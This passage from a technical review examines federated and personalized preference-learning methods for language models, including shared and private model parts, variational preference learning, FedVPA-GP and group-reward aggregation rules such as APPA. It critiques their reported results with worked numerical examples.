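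Local fine-tuning raised FedGD's accuracy by only 1.6 to 3.8 points, compared with about 45 points in the simulation with equal groups. The model already predicted 60% to 70% of everyone's labels before personalization, so opposing groups had not cancelled out its preferences. The data barely test the mechanism FedGD is meant to exploit, because these annotators seem to share most of what the model can learn about their judgments.

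They also made far more comparisons than ordinary users would, about 4,250 each on average. Ten local steps in the simulation use 160 comparisons, while a chatbot user with 13 couldn't fill a single batch. Grouping may still have an advantage for such users, because choosing between two ready-made selectors with opposite preferences, each right 92% of the time, requires very little data. Two labels that favor the same selector give odds of about 130 to 1 that it is the better match. None of these experiments compares the two approaches when clients have so few labels.

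## A shared model with a private part for each client

Fine-tuning every weight of a shared model takes more comparisons than most users make. A developer can instead split the model in advance, so that all clients train one part together and each client keeps another part private. The private part may be a short vector representing the client's tastes, a block of weights inside the language model, or a hidden variable that a network infers from the client's labels.

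### One representation and one vector per person

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write the reward of person i as

rᵢ(x, y) = ⟨ψ(φ(x, y)), θᵢ⟩

Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features of the prompt and response, which can come from a late layer of a pretrained language model. The shared function ψ compresses these features to k numbers, with k much smaller than d. The vector θᵢ holds person i's weights for these numbers, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

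Suppose k is 2 and ψ measures brevity and humor. A brief, dry answer gets (1, 0), and a long, funny one gets (0, 1). The brief answer scores 1.5 higher than the funny one for someone with weights (2, 0.5), but 2 lower for someone with weights (−1, 1). The formula therefore includes the interaction between annotator and response that a personal reward requires, since it can rank the same two answers differently for different people.

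The realizability assumption is that some ψ in the chosen class, together with one vector of k numbers per person, reproduces everyone's true reward exactly. It fails if k is too small, for example when one user cares about citations and k numbers are too few to represent that preference along with the others.

Park and colleagues also assume that people's vectors together span all k dimensions. If nobody cared about humor, the labels would contain no information about how to measure it. Under this diversity assumption, they show that learning ψ from everyone's data reduces the number of comparisons each person needs for a given accuracy. When ψ is linear, counting unknowns gives a rough idea of the gain. A model trained on one person's data alone has d unknown weights. With N people, each person has k weights of their own plus a share of the kd entries in ψ, or k + kd/N. For d = 768, k =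 5 and N = 1,000, that is about 9 unknowns instead of 768. Noisy labels raise the number of comparisons needed in both cases.

A private vector also keeps opposite tastes from canceling. Suppose one client always prefers the funnier answer and has a humor weight of +1, while another always prefers the drier answer and has a weight of −1. The second client's label and weight are both reversed, so the two minus signs cancel in the gradient for ψ, and both clients' updates make ψ measure humor more strongly. This corresponds to sharing a and keeping b on the client in the earlier two-parameter model, where the margin was a · b.

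Park and colleagues analyze a centralized algorithm, which pools all users' datasets and fits ψ and all the vectors θᵢ jointly by maximum likelihood. A federated version could keep θᵢ on the client and average only the updates to ψ, but the guarantee wouldn't cover client drift or outdated vectors. If ψ changes while a client sits out ten rounds, that client's old θᵢ no longer fits the new features.

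Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, put the shared structure inside an adapter instead:

Θᵢ = Θ_init + BWᵢ

Everyone starts from the parameters Θ_init and shares the matrix B, while Wᵢ belongs to person i. The reward no longer has to be linear in a personal vector. Liu and colleagues assume that it changes smoothly with the parameters and that bounded parameters can reproduce each person's true reward. They don't require the true parameters to share a B, so their guarantee includes a bias term that depends on how diverse the preferences are. They claim a lower sample complexity than full fine-tuning or separate adapters. They too formulate a joint problem, with all users' parameters side by side in one large matrix.

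The personal part is much larger here. In the earlier 768 × 768 example, sharing B leaves 6,144 of the 12,288 adapter numbers personal for a single matrix. On the Reddit summaries, the method predicted 74.65% of labels correctly with Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. These annotators seem to agree on much of what a model can learn, so there is little room for a larger gain on this data.

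### FedPDPO: a shared adapter and private heads

The reward models of Park and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues score responses. FedPDPO, by Zhu and colleagues, personalizes the language model that writes them. Its clients share a LoRA adapter on a frozen base model. Each client has three private parts: a small "bottleneck" network that processes the model's features, the final layer that turns features into word probabilities (the language-model head), and a second head that gives each response a score. One round has four steps:

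1. The server sends the shared adapter to all clients.
2. Each client freezes the adapter and trains its private parts.
3. It then freezes the private parts, trains the adapter and uploads it.
4. The server averages the adapters, weighted by the clients' amounts of data.

The loss combines the ordinary DPO margin with the margin from the scoring head:

Δ = Δ_DPO + w · s · Δ_score, with loss −log σ(βΔ)

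The factor s is the average size of Δ_DPO in the batch divided by the average size of Δ_score, smoothed over time. It puts both margins on the same scale, so they contribute equally on average when w = 1. Zhu and colleagues increase w linearly over the rounds because they expect DPO's implicit reward to generalize poorly when clients' preferences differ.

The scoring head doesn't generate text, however, and it can learn preferences that the language model would otherwise have to learn. Suppose β is 0.1 and Δ_DPO is 5, which gives a gradient weight of 0.38. If the scoring head adds another 5, bringing the total to 10, the weight falls to 0.27, so the same label changes the language model less. Better label predictions from the scoring head wouldn't make the generated text suit the client any better.

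The private part is also large. In the seven-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues used, the language-model head alone would have 131 million weights, about 31 times as many as the adapter they sent each round. Each client would have to train all 131 million on its own comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues report average accuracy gains of up to 4.80% on several preference datasets, both within one subject area and across areas. They motivate the design by showing that DPO loses accuracy on a code-vulnerability dataset when data are distributed unevenly across clients. Secure code is presumably better for every client, so that loss is weak evidence about what happens when clients' tastes conflict.

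### pFedDPO: private adapters on a shared base

Jiang and Sarkar reverse the division in pFedDPO. The clients share the whole base model, and each keeps a private adapter. In every round, a client loads the current base, restores its own adapter and takes several DPO steps on both at once. It uploads only the change to the base, and the server averages these changes with equal weights.

This gives up the saving in communication that is the usual reason for using adapters. In the test model, DistilGPT-2, the private adapters have about 147,000 parameters, but each client uploads changes to all 82 million parameters of the base. For a model with seven billion parameters, the upload would again be about 13.5 GB per round. The loss also does nothing to keep a client's tastes in the adapter and common knowledge in the base. The same labels train both, and the base has more than 500 times as many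 parameters that could absorb a client's tastes.

The theory extends Jiang's convergence bound for federated DPO, including its doubtful drift term. Let Fᵢ(θ) be client i's loss with the best possible adapter for base θ. With that adapter, the loss has zero gradient in every direction the adapter can express, so only the remaining disagreement affects the base. The bound replaces the gradient diversity κ² with the diversity of these remaining gradients, κ_eff², and adds a term for adapters that haven't converged. Jiang and Sarkar prove only that κ_eff² is approximately no larger than κ², and only if the clients' adapters work in similar directions. The adapters modify six attention matrices, so disagreement in the other weights remains at any rank.

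The tests repeated Jiang's setup of five clients with 120 comparisons each. These are the approximate results on SHP after 80 rounds:

| | Gradient norm | Training loss | Accuracy on training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized DPO | 0.70 | 0.10 (unstable) | 75% |
| Federated DPO | 0.20 | 0.05 | 82% |
| pFedDPO | 0.02 | 0.06 | 80% |

The centralized run processed only a fifth as many comparisons per step, so its poor result isn't a fair benchmark.

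The low gradient norm means that pFedDPO came closer to a point where its own objective stops changing. Federated DPO has a different objective, so we can't rank the two models by comparing their gradient norms. A client benefits when the model favors the responses the client prefers, and the fully shared model did slightly better on that measure.

This experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from personalization. Jiang and Sarkar describe the data as non-IID (differently distributed across clients), but they state in their limitations section that they split the comparisons at random. The labels also come from collective votes, so no client has preferences of its own for its adapter to learn. They attribute the 10-point spread in accuracy between clients to heterogeneous preferences, but chance alone would produce a spread of about 8 points across five random sets of 120 comparisons.

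On HH-RLHF, pFedDPO reached about 95% accuracy and federated DPO about 92%. But in another plot with the same settings, pFedDPO's average is 90% to 92%, so its 3-point lead is no larger than the gap between the two plots. All these accuracies are for pairs that the models had trained on about eight times each.

The SHP numbers are also inconsistent. A pair that the model orders wrongly has a loss of at least 0.69. If the model orders 20% of the training pairs wrongly, the average loss must be at least 0.14, but the reported loss is 0.06. The reported loss may come from a few recent batches, or the accuracy may use raw probabilities instead of the DPO margin.

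Jiang and Sarkar also report that pFedDPO's gradient diversity on SHP fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200. They acknowledge that ordinary training progress may explain part of this drop, but it could explain all of it. When the loss on a pair falls from 0.69 to 0.06, the gradient weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.06, and diversity depends on the square of that weight. As a better test, they propose measuring diversity with the adapters switched on and off at the same base model.

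Even the final diversity of 150 would mean that the clients are far from agreement. A client's gradient would typically differ from the average by about 12, which is about 600 times the average's reported norm of 0.02. Either the clients' gradients are still large but mostly cancel out, or the two measurements use different scales.

### Variational preference learning

A client with few labels can't train many private weights, but it may have enough labels to show which known kind of taste it has. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each annotator a hidden vector z. The reward r(y, z) depends on the response and on z together, so changing z can change which response wins. Training works as follows:

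1. An encoder network reads several labelled comparisons from one person and outputs a normal distribution q over z.
2. The program draws a z from q.
3. The reward model uses this z to predict the person's labels.
4. Training adjusts both networks to make the labels more probable, with a penalty if q moves away from a fixed distribution p, the prior.

The penalty comes from the probability of the labels when z is unknown. Computing that probability exactly would require averaging over every possible z. Variational inference replaces its logarithm with a lower bound that is easier to compute:

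log ∫ p(labels | z) p(z) dz ≥ E_q[log p(labels | z)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The bound follows from multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the integral, which turns the integral into an average over q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The first term on the right measures how well the guessed z explains the labels. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the prior.

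Suppose, for example, that z has only two values. Half of all people pick the brief answer 90% of the time, and the other half pick it 10% of the time. One person picks the brief answer three times in a row. The exact log-probability is log(0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³) = −1.01. If the encoder assigns this person to the brief type with certainty, the first term is −0.32 and the penalty is log 2, or 0.69, so the bound is also −1.01. If the encoder keeps the prior's even split, the penalty is zero but the bound drops to −3.61.

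Poddar and colleagues trained centrally and tested the method on three simulated robot tasks and two language tasks with conflicting preferences. They report improvements of 10% to 25% over earlier methods on the language tasks. The method requires only the usual comparisons and a record of which labels came from the same person.

### Why few labels make the variable collapse

The penalty for specifying a person's taste applies once, while the benefit grows with the number of labels that the taste helps to predict. In the two-type example, the best model that ignores z gives every label a probability of one half. Using z does not improve a person's average log-probability with one label, but improves it by 0.22 with two labels and by about 4.1 with 13.

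Training can easily miss a small gain from using z. Early on, the reward model has not learned to use z, so moving q away from the prior incurs a penalty without improving label predictions. The encoder therefore stays near the prior and outputs almost the same distribution for everyone. A z drawn from that distribution is mostly noise, so the reward model learns to ignore z, a failure called posterior collapse.

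Koo and colleagues argue that federated training makes collapse more likely because each client has few labels, which often reflect only one kind of preference. Their plots for FedVPL, a direct federated version of variational preference learning, show the two kinds of client mixed together throughout training.

### FedVPA-GP: other clients as the prior

Koo and colleagues' own method, FedVPA-GP, trains a binary selector with a hidden vector of 32 numbers. It changes the prior and adds a loss that separates clients. In place of a standard normal distribution, client i uses a mixture of the distributions that other clients reported in the previous round:

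pᵢ(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ N(z; μⱼ, σⱼ²)

Each participating client sends the server its average μ and σ², a total of 64 numbers (256 bytes) from which the server can learn something about the client's tastes. The mixture prior reduces the KL penalty for a distinctive taste if another client shares it. A distribution with unit variance centered at a distance of 5 from the origin has a penalty of 12.5 under a standard normal prior, but at most log 2, or 0.69, under a mixture that contains the same distribution with weight one half.

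Each client learns its own weights wⱼ. It stores a trainable value for each peer, adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. This approximates drawing one peer at random while still allowing gradient training. Peers whose distributions resemble the client's own reduce the penalty, so they gain weight.

These weights can hardly develop in the largest experiment, which trains 10 of its 100 clients in each of 50 rounds. A client trains in about five rounds and receives the distributions of 10 peers each time, so it receives a given peer's distribution only 0.5 times on average. With 10 clients and five per round, it would receive each peer's distribution about 12 times.

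The separating loss uses two vectors at right angles, called prototypes. The server sorts the clients' averages into two groups with balanced k-means, and each client then pulls its z toward its group's prototype. This pull has a weight of 1 in the loss, compared with 0.01 for the divergence from the prior, so the two clear clusters in plots of FedVPA-GP's hidden vectors are to be expected. If "balanced" means equal group sizes, then with eight clients of one kind and two of the other, three of the eight would be placed in the wrong group.

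### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Koo and colleagues tested FedVPA-GP on their division of HH-RLHF into helpfulness clients and harmlessness clients. A GPT-4-class model judged whether the trained model's responses were better than the frozen starting model's. The table gives win rates in percent, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness.

| | Qwen-2 0.5B, 10 clients | Qwen-2 0.5B, 100 clients | Gemma-2B, 10 clients | Gemma-2B, 100 clients |
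|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO | 48.1 / 77.3 | 41.5 / 67.2 | 52.3 / 83.1 | 41.2 / 75.3 |
| FedBiscuit | 48.9 / 75.1 | 42.3 / 69.4 | 51.7 / 82.5 | 43.4 / 76.1 |
| FedVPL | 62.2 / 84.6 | 53.1 / 77.3 | 66.8 / 89.2 | 53.3 / 80.4 |
| FedVPA-GP | 66.5 / 89.2 | 55.2 / 82.3 | 73.2 / 96.3 | 60.2 / 92.5 |

FedVPA-GP also did well when the groups differed in size. With Qwen and 10 clients, its win rates were 68.3% and 87.2% when eight clients held helpfulness data, and 64.9% and 90.3% when two did.

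Another test used 20 clients, 10 of which took part in training. For the other 10, Koo and colleagues ran the encoder on each client's own labelled data without changing any weights. Between the training clients and the new ones, FedVPA-GP's two win rates fell from 65.3% to 63.2% and from 94.3% to 91.2%. FedVPL's fell from 56.2% to 49.3% and from 83.8% to 75.2%.

Most of FedVPA-GP's advantage over FedBiscuit doesn't seem to come from personalization. Averaged over both models, both criteria and all three client counts (10, 50 and 100), FedVPA-GP leads FedBiscuit by 15.7 points, and FedVPL leads it by 9.2. If FedVPL's hidden variable has collapsed, FedVPL acts as a single shared selector, so personalization can't explain its 9.2-point lead. FedVPL's drop on new clients suggests that the collapse was incomplete, but that drop is uncertain.

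The uncertainty comes from the evaluation, which used up to 30 responses at a time. With 30 responses and a win rate of 66%, the standard error is about 9 points. The main results list errors of only 1 to 3 points, which would require averaging over many such evaluations. According to the appendix, the judge was asked which response was "more helpful and harmless" for both criteria. The trained model's response was always "A", so a judge that favors the first response would raise every method's win rate.

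### Can the hidden variable represent a taste?

FedVPA-GP uses z differently from Poddar and colleagues' method. It adjusts the scores for "A" and "B" using z alone, so a fixed z can represent only a preference for one position, "A" or "B". Whether z is fixed depends on how the program obtains it, which Koo and colleagues describe inconsistently.

Their notation gives each client one distribution, inferred from its whole dataset, which would make z fixed for each client. Suppose the selector favors response a over b by 0.5, and a client's z adds 2 to the score for "A", the label of the response shown first. The client then picks whichever response comes first. No fixed shift in that score can make the client pick b in both orders.

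The training algorithm instead computes z from the training comparisons, using the model's internal features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Koo and colleagues describe the same input on their project page. The algorithm averages the results into one distribution per client only afterward, to send to the server.

Here the encoder's input depends on the label that the selector is supposed to predict. The difference is A minus B if the annotator chose A, and B minus A otherwise. The language model reads A before B, so their features probably differ systematically, and the sign of the difference can reveal which one the annotator chose. For Qwen, Koo and colleagues also randomly drop the selector's own scores half of the time, so that z must "carry the full predictive signal". When the scores are dropped, the selector can predict the label only if z indicates whether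 the annotator chose A or B.

The chosen-minus-rejected difference can't be computed for the new responses that the server labels later, because they have no labels yet. The algorithm lists three options: take z from the data, use the client's average, or run the encoder on unspecified features. A z taken from labelled training pairs would describe those pairs rather than the new ones. The client's average is again a fixed shift. The encoder could take A minus B as input without a label, but all clients share one encoder, so the same pair would give the same z for every client.

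As the formulas are written, then, no option gives the selector a term that depends on both the client and the content of a new pair. The language model also receives z and could write differently for each client, but it learns from the selector's labels. The published win rates may reflect better shared training, or the code may differ from the formulas. To test whether z represents a client's taste, one could swap the z of a helpfulness client with that of a harmlessness client and present the same pairs in both orders. If it does, the selector should change its choice on some pairs, and the change should be the same in both orders.

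The formula is easy to fix by adding ⟨z, ψ(A) − ψ(B)⟩ to the margin instead of a fixed shift. This would let z change how the content is valued, and would give the personal part the same form as the reward of Park and colleagues.

### New clients

A client that joins after training has no labels at first, so its private part needs a default value.

| Method | Shared by everyone | Specific to one client | Possible default without labels |
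|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Representation ψ | Vector θᵢ | Average of other people's vectors |
| Liu and colleagues | Matrix B | Matrix Wᵢ | Zero, which gives the initial reward model |
| FedPDPO | Adapter | Bottleneck and two heads | Their initial values |
| pFedDPO | Whole base model | Adapter | Zero, which gives the base model alone |
| Variational preference learning | Encoder and reward model | Hidden vector z | Draws from the prior |
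| FedVPA-GP | Encoder and selector | Hidden vector z and peer weights | Draws from an equal mixture of other clients |

None of these defaults depends on the new user's tastes, but they can lead to different answers. In the earlier 70/30 example, A wins slightly more than half of the comparisons, but B has the higher average reward. Averaging the personal vectors in Park and colleagues' method gives the average reward, which favors B, but it requires the other clients to disclose their vectors or at least their sum. With variational preference learning, the developer could draw many values of z and average the predicted probabilities, which favors A. Averaging the rewards over the same draws would favor B.

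The defaults for FedPDPO and pFedDPO have a different problem, because the shared part was trained together with other clients' private parts. A new pFedDPO client uses the base model without an adapter, although the participating clients trained that model with adapters. A new FedPDPO client combines the trained adapter with a bottleneck and heads that haven't adjusted to it. Either default might work worse than ordinary federated DPO, and Jiang and Sarkar report accuracy only for clients that took part in training.

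The size of the private part matters once the user starts labelling. With the representation fixed, a handful of comparisons can begin to give estimates of five weights, but an adapter with 147,000 parameters would easily overfit so few comparisons. A hidden variable needs only a pass through the encoder, with no training on the new client.

Poddar and colleagues further reduce the number of labels needed by choosing questions whose answers should reveal the most about z. In the two-type example, one choice between a brief and a detailed answer raises the probability of the correct type from 50% to 90% nine times out of ten. A question that both types answer the same way leaves it at 50%.

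## Combining the rewards of several groups into one training signal

A public chatbot that doesn't know who is asking can't use model components private to each group, so one model has to serve every group. Each group can still keep its own reward model and use it to score the shared model's responses. The server then has several scores for each response but needs a single number to train on. FedBiscuit handles a similar problem by majority vote, which ignores how strongly each group prefers a response. The methods in this section combine the scores instead.

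### PluralLLM: predicting what a group prefers

*PluralLLM* trains one small transformer to predict how any group would answer a survey question. A data point consists of x, an embedding of a question together with one answer, and y, the share of the group that gives that answer. In each training step, a client shows the predictor m of its group's data points as context and asks it to predict the rest. The loss for one predicted point is

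ℓᵢ = −log p(yᵢ | x₁, y₁, …, xₘ, yₘ, xᵢ)

The published formula lacks the minus sign, so it is a quantity to maximize.

Unlike the pairwise loss, this loss scores one answer at a time, so it has no reward margin, and adding a constant to every prediction changes its value. Its target is a share such as 0.7, which already combines many people's answers. If p is a normal distribution of fixed width, the loss is a squared error, so predicting 0.9 for a share of 0.7 is as bad as predicting 0.5. Training on a pairwise loss instead keeps widening the margin for any label that nothing contradicts.

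The third difference is that the predictor is given context examples along with the question. A predictor given only the question can't fit two countries that answer it differently. The examples can show which country is meant, so the same weights can give both answers. A new group needs only a few examples and no training.

The researchers trained the predictor by federated averaging on 60% of the groups in a Pew survey dataset and tested it on the other 40%. They report that it converged 46% faster than with centralized training, because the loss came within their threshold after 634 rounds instead of 1,180 epochs. But each round contains six local epochs, so the federated run passed over each group's data about 3,800 times, compared with 1,180 times for the centralized run. The federated run therefore needed about three times as much computation, though it could still finish sooner because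 clients work in parallel.

The 4% improvement is in the predictor's average score on the unseen groups over four runs. No language model was aligned in this test. Both procedures ran for 1,300 rounds or epochs, so the federated predictor again made six times as many passes, which may explain its better score.

### From group scores to a model update

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* puts these predictors to work as reward models. The server first fine-tunes Gemma-2-2B on survey questions. Then it repeats four steps:

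1. The language model answers a batch of questions, and the server sends the questions and answers to all groups.
2. Each group's predictor estimates how the group would answer, and the client scores the model's answer by its similarity to that estimate.
3. The groups return their scores, one per answer.
4. The server combines the scores for each answer into one reward and updates the language model with PPO.

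The clients never train or download the language model. In one task, the model must give the share of "a typical group" that would choose each of four options, and in the other it must rank the options. The prompt doesn't name a country, so the same answer has to suit every country. Some of the conflict in these experiments therefore comes from the prompt, since the model could give different answers if the prompt named the country.

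### Four rules, and an example in which they disagree

Let r_g be group g's reward for a response and N the number of groups. The minimum rule uses the lowest r_g, the maximum rule the highest, and the average rule their mean. All three belong to a family that Park and colleagues studied:

(1/α) · log[ (1/N) Σ exp(α r_g) ]

The combined reward becomes the minimum of the groups' rewards as α goes to minus infinity, their average at α = 0, and their maximum as α goes to plus infinity.

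The adaptive rule replaces the single α with a weight for each group, which depends on h_g, the group's past average reward:

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ exp((1 − h_j)/0.1), with combined reward log[ (1/N) Σ exp(α_g r_g) ]

When the server combines the groups' rewards, a group whose past rewards are 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times as much weight. If the groups' current rewards are similar, the server uses their average instead.

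The server computes a fairness index to decide whether the groups' rewards are similar. For each response, it divides the standard deviation of the groups' rewards by their mean to get the coefficient of variation c. The index is the average of 1/(1 + c²) over all responses. It equals 1 when every group gets the same reward.

Consider three groups and two responses:

| | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
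|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |
| Group 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | B |
| Group 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | A |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.30 | A |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.63 | B |
| Adaptive, past rewards 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.130 | A |
| Adaptive, past rewards 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.150 | 0.296 | B |
| Fairness index | 0.85 | 0.88 | |

The minimum rule favors A because the worst-served group gets a higher reward under A, and the maximum rule favors A because the best-served group does too. The adaptive rule's choice depends on which group did badly in the past. B has the higher fairness index, even though it gives the worst-served group a lower reward.

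The index can also be higher when every group gets a lower reward. It is 1 if three groups each get 0.2, but 0.99 if they get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It also depends on whether researchers measure distance or similarity. If two groups are at distances of 0.04 and 0.08 from the model's answer, the index is 0.90, but if the client reports the same results as similarities of 0.96 and 0.92, it is 0.9995.

### Results of the December 2025 evaluation

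For the ranking task, one of the rewards gives points for each option in the correct position, with more points for higher positions. With four options, getting only the first and last right earns 4 + 1 of 10 possible points, or 0.5. The researchers call this a Borda reward, but it is not the Borda count of voting theory. Training on it gave these results:

| Rule | Average score | Worst group's score | Fairness index |
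|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The adaptive rule had the best average score and fairness index, but the average rule had a higher worst-group score. The researchers write that the adaptive rule's worst-group score was 0.61, but their table lists 0.61 as its average score. Their claim that the adaptive rule best protects the worst-served group is therefore wrong for this reward.

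For predicting shares, they recommend the adaptive rule with either cosine similarity or Wasserstein distance (how far probability must move between options to turn one distribution into the other) as the reward. But with these rewards the adaptive rule probably never took effect, because the server switches to plain averaging when the fairness index reaches 0.9, and the fine-tuned model already had an index of 0.97 or 0.98 before PPO began. With the Wasserstein reward, the adaptive and average rules ended with the same average distance (0.05), worst-group distance (0.06) and fairness index (0.99). The maximum rule had the lowest average distance (0.03) but the largest distance for the worst group (0.07).

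The paper also defines the Wasserstein reward as the distance itself, so a better answer gets a lower reward. Under that definition, the minimum rule would select the best-served group's reward. The code presumably reverses the sign.

### APPA

In April 2026 Srewa and colleagues published APPA, a revised version of the adaptive rule. They define every reward as a similarity between 0 and 1, and they raise the threshold for switching to the average from 0.9 to 0.99 so that the adaptive weights stay in use longer. A group's past reward is now a moving average, 0.8 times the old value plus 0.2 times the group's latest average reward.

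The evaluation used the countries in GlobalOpinionQA and the US groups in OpinionQA. The table gives the average score followed by the worst group's score, both measured against the predictor's estimates.

| | Before PPO | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Countries, predicting shares** | | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
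| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| **Countries, ranking** | | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
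| **US groups, ranking** | | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

For countries, APPA beat both fixed rules on both measures. For US groups, the ranking results are mixed. The worst group scored higher under the minimum rule than under APPA with Llama and Qwen, and with Gemma and Qwen it scored highest before PPO began. When the models predicted shares for US groups, APPA led with Gemma and Llama, but with Qwen the minimum rule averaged 0.82 and APPA 0.78. Srewa and colleagues suggest that the smallest model responds too weakly to the reward.

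APPA's headline claim, an improvement of up to 28% for the worst group over the average rule, comes from Gemma's ranking of countries' answers (0.461 against 0.359). Before any fine-tuning, Gemma scored 0.434 for its worst group, so APPA's gain over the original model is about 6%.

The adaptive weights probably did not cause all these gains. With many groups, each α_g is small, so the combined reward is nearly proportional to Σ α_g r_g, a weighted average. The weights differ much only if the groups' past rewards do. When Qwen began learning to predict countries' shares, its worst group was 0.006 below the average, which would give that group 6% more weight than a typical one. Even at the end of the average rule's run, the gap was only 0.020, which would give the worst group 22% more weight. Such small differences can hardly explain why Qwen improved by 0.094 with APPA and got slightly worse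 with the average rule. The average rule's run may have failed, and the results include no error estimates or repeated runs.

On this task, the average rule's fairness index is exactly 0.0300 below the minimum rule's for all three models (0.9695 and 0.9995 for Gemma, for example). Gaps between separate training runs rarely match to four decimal places, and Srewa and colleagues don't explain the pattern.

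### The case for protecting the worst-off group

Max-min alignment chooses the language model whose worst-served group is served as well as possible. MaxMin-RLHF, a centralized method that Srewa and colleagues describe, trains a reward model for each group and updates the language model with the group that currently does worst. The argument for this goal needs four premises:

1. One model must serve all groups.
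2. Every group has a claim to be served, however few people belong to it.
3. A gain for a well-served group can't make up for a loss to the worst-served one.
4. The groups' rewards show, on a common scale, how well the model serves each of them.

If all four hold, the lowest group reward is the number to maximize.

The first premise fails whenever the system can tell groups apart and answer them differently. The second is attractive because a small group has little influence on a model trained on pooled labels, but it lets a group of five people decide the outcome for millions. Averaging over groups instead of people has a milder form of this problem, because it gives five people as much weight as a whole country.

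The third premise is the most demanding. It implies that raising the reward of 99 groups by 0.3 makes things worse if it lowers the worst-off group's reward by 0.01. Someone can care more about badly served groups without going that far, for example by choosing a moderately negative α in Park and colleagues' family of functions.

The fourth premise makes the minimum rule vulnerable to noise. Suppose nine groups give a good response 0.7 and a bad one 0.6, while the tenth group's predictor returns random numbers between 0.3 and 0.9. The minimum rule then ranks the bad response higher 37.5% of the time. The average rule never does, because the nine reliable groups outweigh any error the tenth can make. Small groups are likely to be the noisy ones, because a survey share near one half has a standard error of 7 percentage points with 50 respondents, compared with 1.6 points with 1,000.

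Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, discuss partial pooling, a remedy for sparse groups that moves a small group's estimate toward that of a larger population. This reduces noise but also hides some of what makes the group different. They add that equal weighting depends on how the groups are drawn, because splitting one perspective into two can double its influence. The minimum rule avoids this problem, since duplicating a group leaves the minimum unchanged. However, dividing a group into parts that differ can still lower the minimum, and each part has fewer respondents.

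The fourth premise also requires a common scale. Subtracting a constant from one person's rewards can reverse a max-min choice, as the discussion of average reward showed. The predictors in APPA avoid arbitrary constants because, for every group, a reward of 1 means that the model matched that group's estimated answers exactly. It is still an assumption that a reward of 0.8 satisfies two groups equally.

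The minimum rule can also fail to favor the model that is best for the worst-off group, because the server takes the minimum separately for each response. Suppose one model's answers to two questions earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 from group 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 from group 2. Another model's answers earn 0.4 from both groups on both questions. Each group's average reward is 0.5 under the first model and 0.4 under the second, but the minimum rule ranks the second model higher because its minimum on each question is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the first. This may be one reason the minimum rule often failed to produce the best score for the worst-off group.

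### Standardized rewards and routing

*Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, a 2026 paper on models that answer questions about images, partly addresses the problems of scale and noise. It handles scale by standardizing each client's rewards by their mean and standard deviation, as described earlier. Suppose client 1's scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and client 2's average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Response A gets 5 from client 1 and 0.4 from client 2, while response B gets 4 and 0.7. The raw average favors A (2.7 to 2.35) because client 1 uses larger numbers. After standardization, A's scores are 1 and −1 and B's are 0.5 and 2, so the average favors B (1.25 to 0).

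Standardization doesn't protect against noisy reward models. Once standardized, the scores of a model that outputs random numbers have the same spread as those of a reliable one, and the random model may gain influence if its raw scores varied little.

Routing limits the effect of noisy reward models. A small network, the router, reads the image, question and response and decides which client's reward model should score that response. The server queries only that client, so a poor reward model affects only the responses routed to it. The February 2026 version of *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* reports an experiment with three clients, one of which had a much weaker reward model. On detailed image descriptions, training with routing led to a judge's score of 7.73, compared with 4.97 for training with the average reward. The three reward models used alone gave 7.11, 3.44 and 7.01. On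 images containing text, however, averaging did as well as routing (8.76 and 8.73).

The later version, from May, tested three clients with different types of multiple-choice questions about images. These are the average accuracies on the clients' own question types:

| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.4% |
| Routing, with standardization | 80.0% |
| Routing, without standardization | 62.1% |
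| Routing, without updating the router during training | 68.4% |
| One reward model from federated averaging | 69.7% |
| Average of the clients' rewards | 62.7% |
| Adaptive rule | 53.3% |

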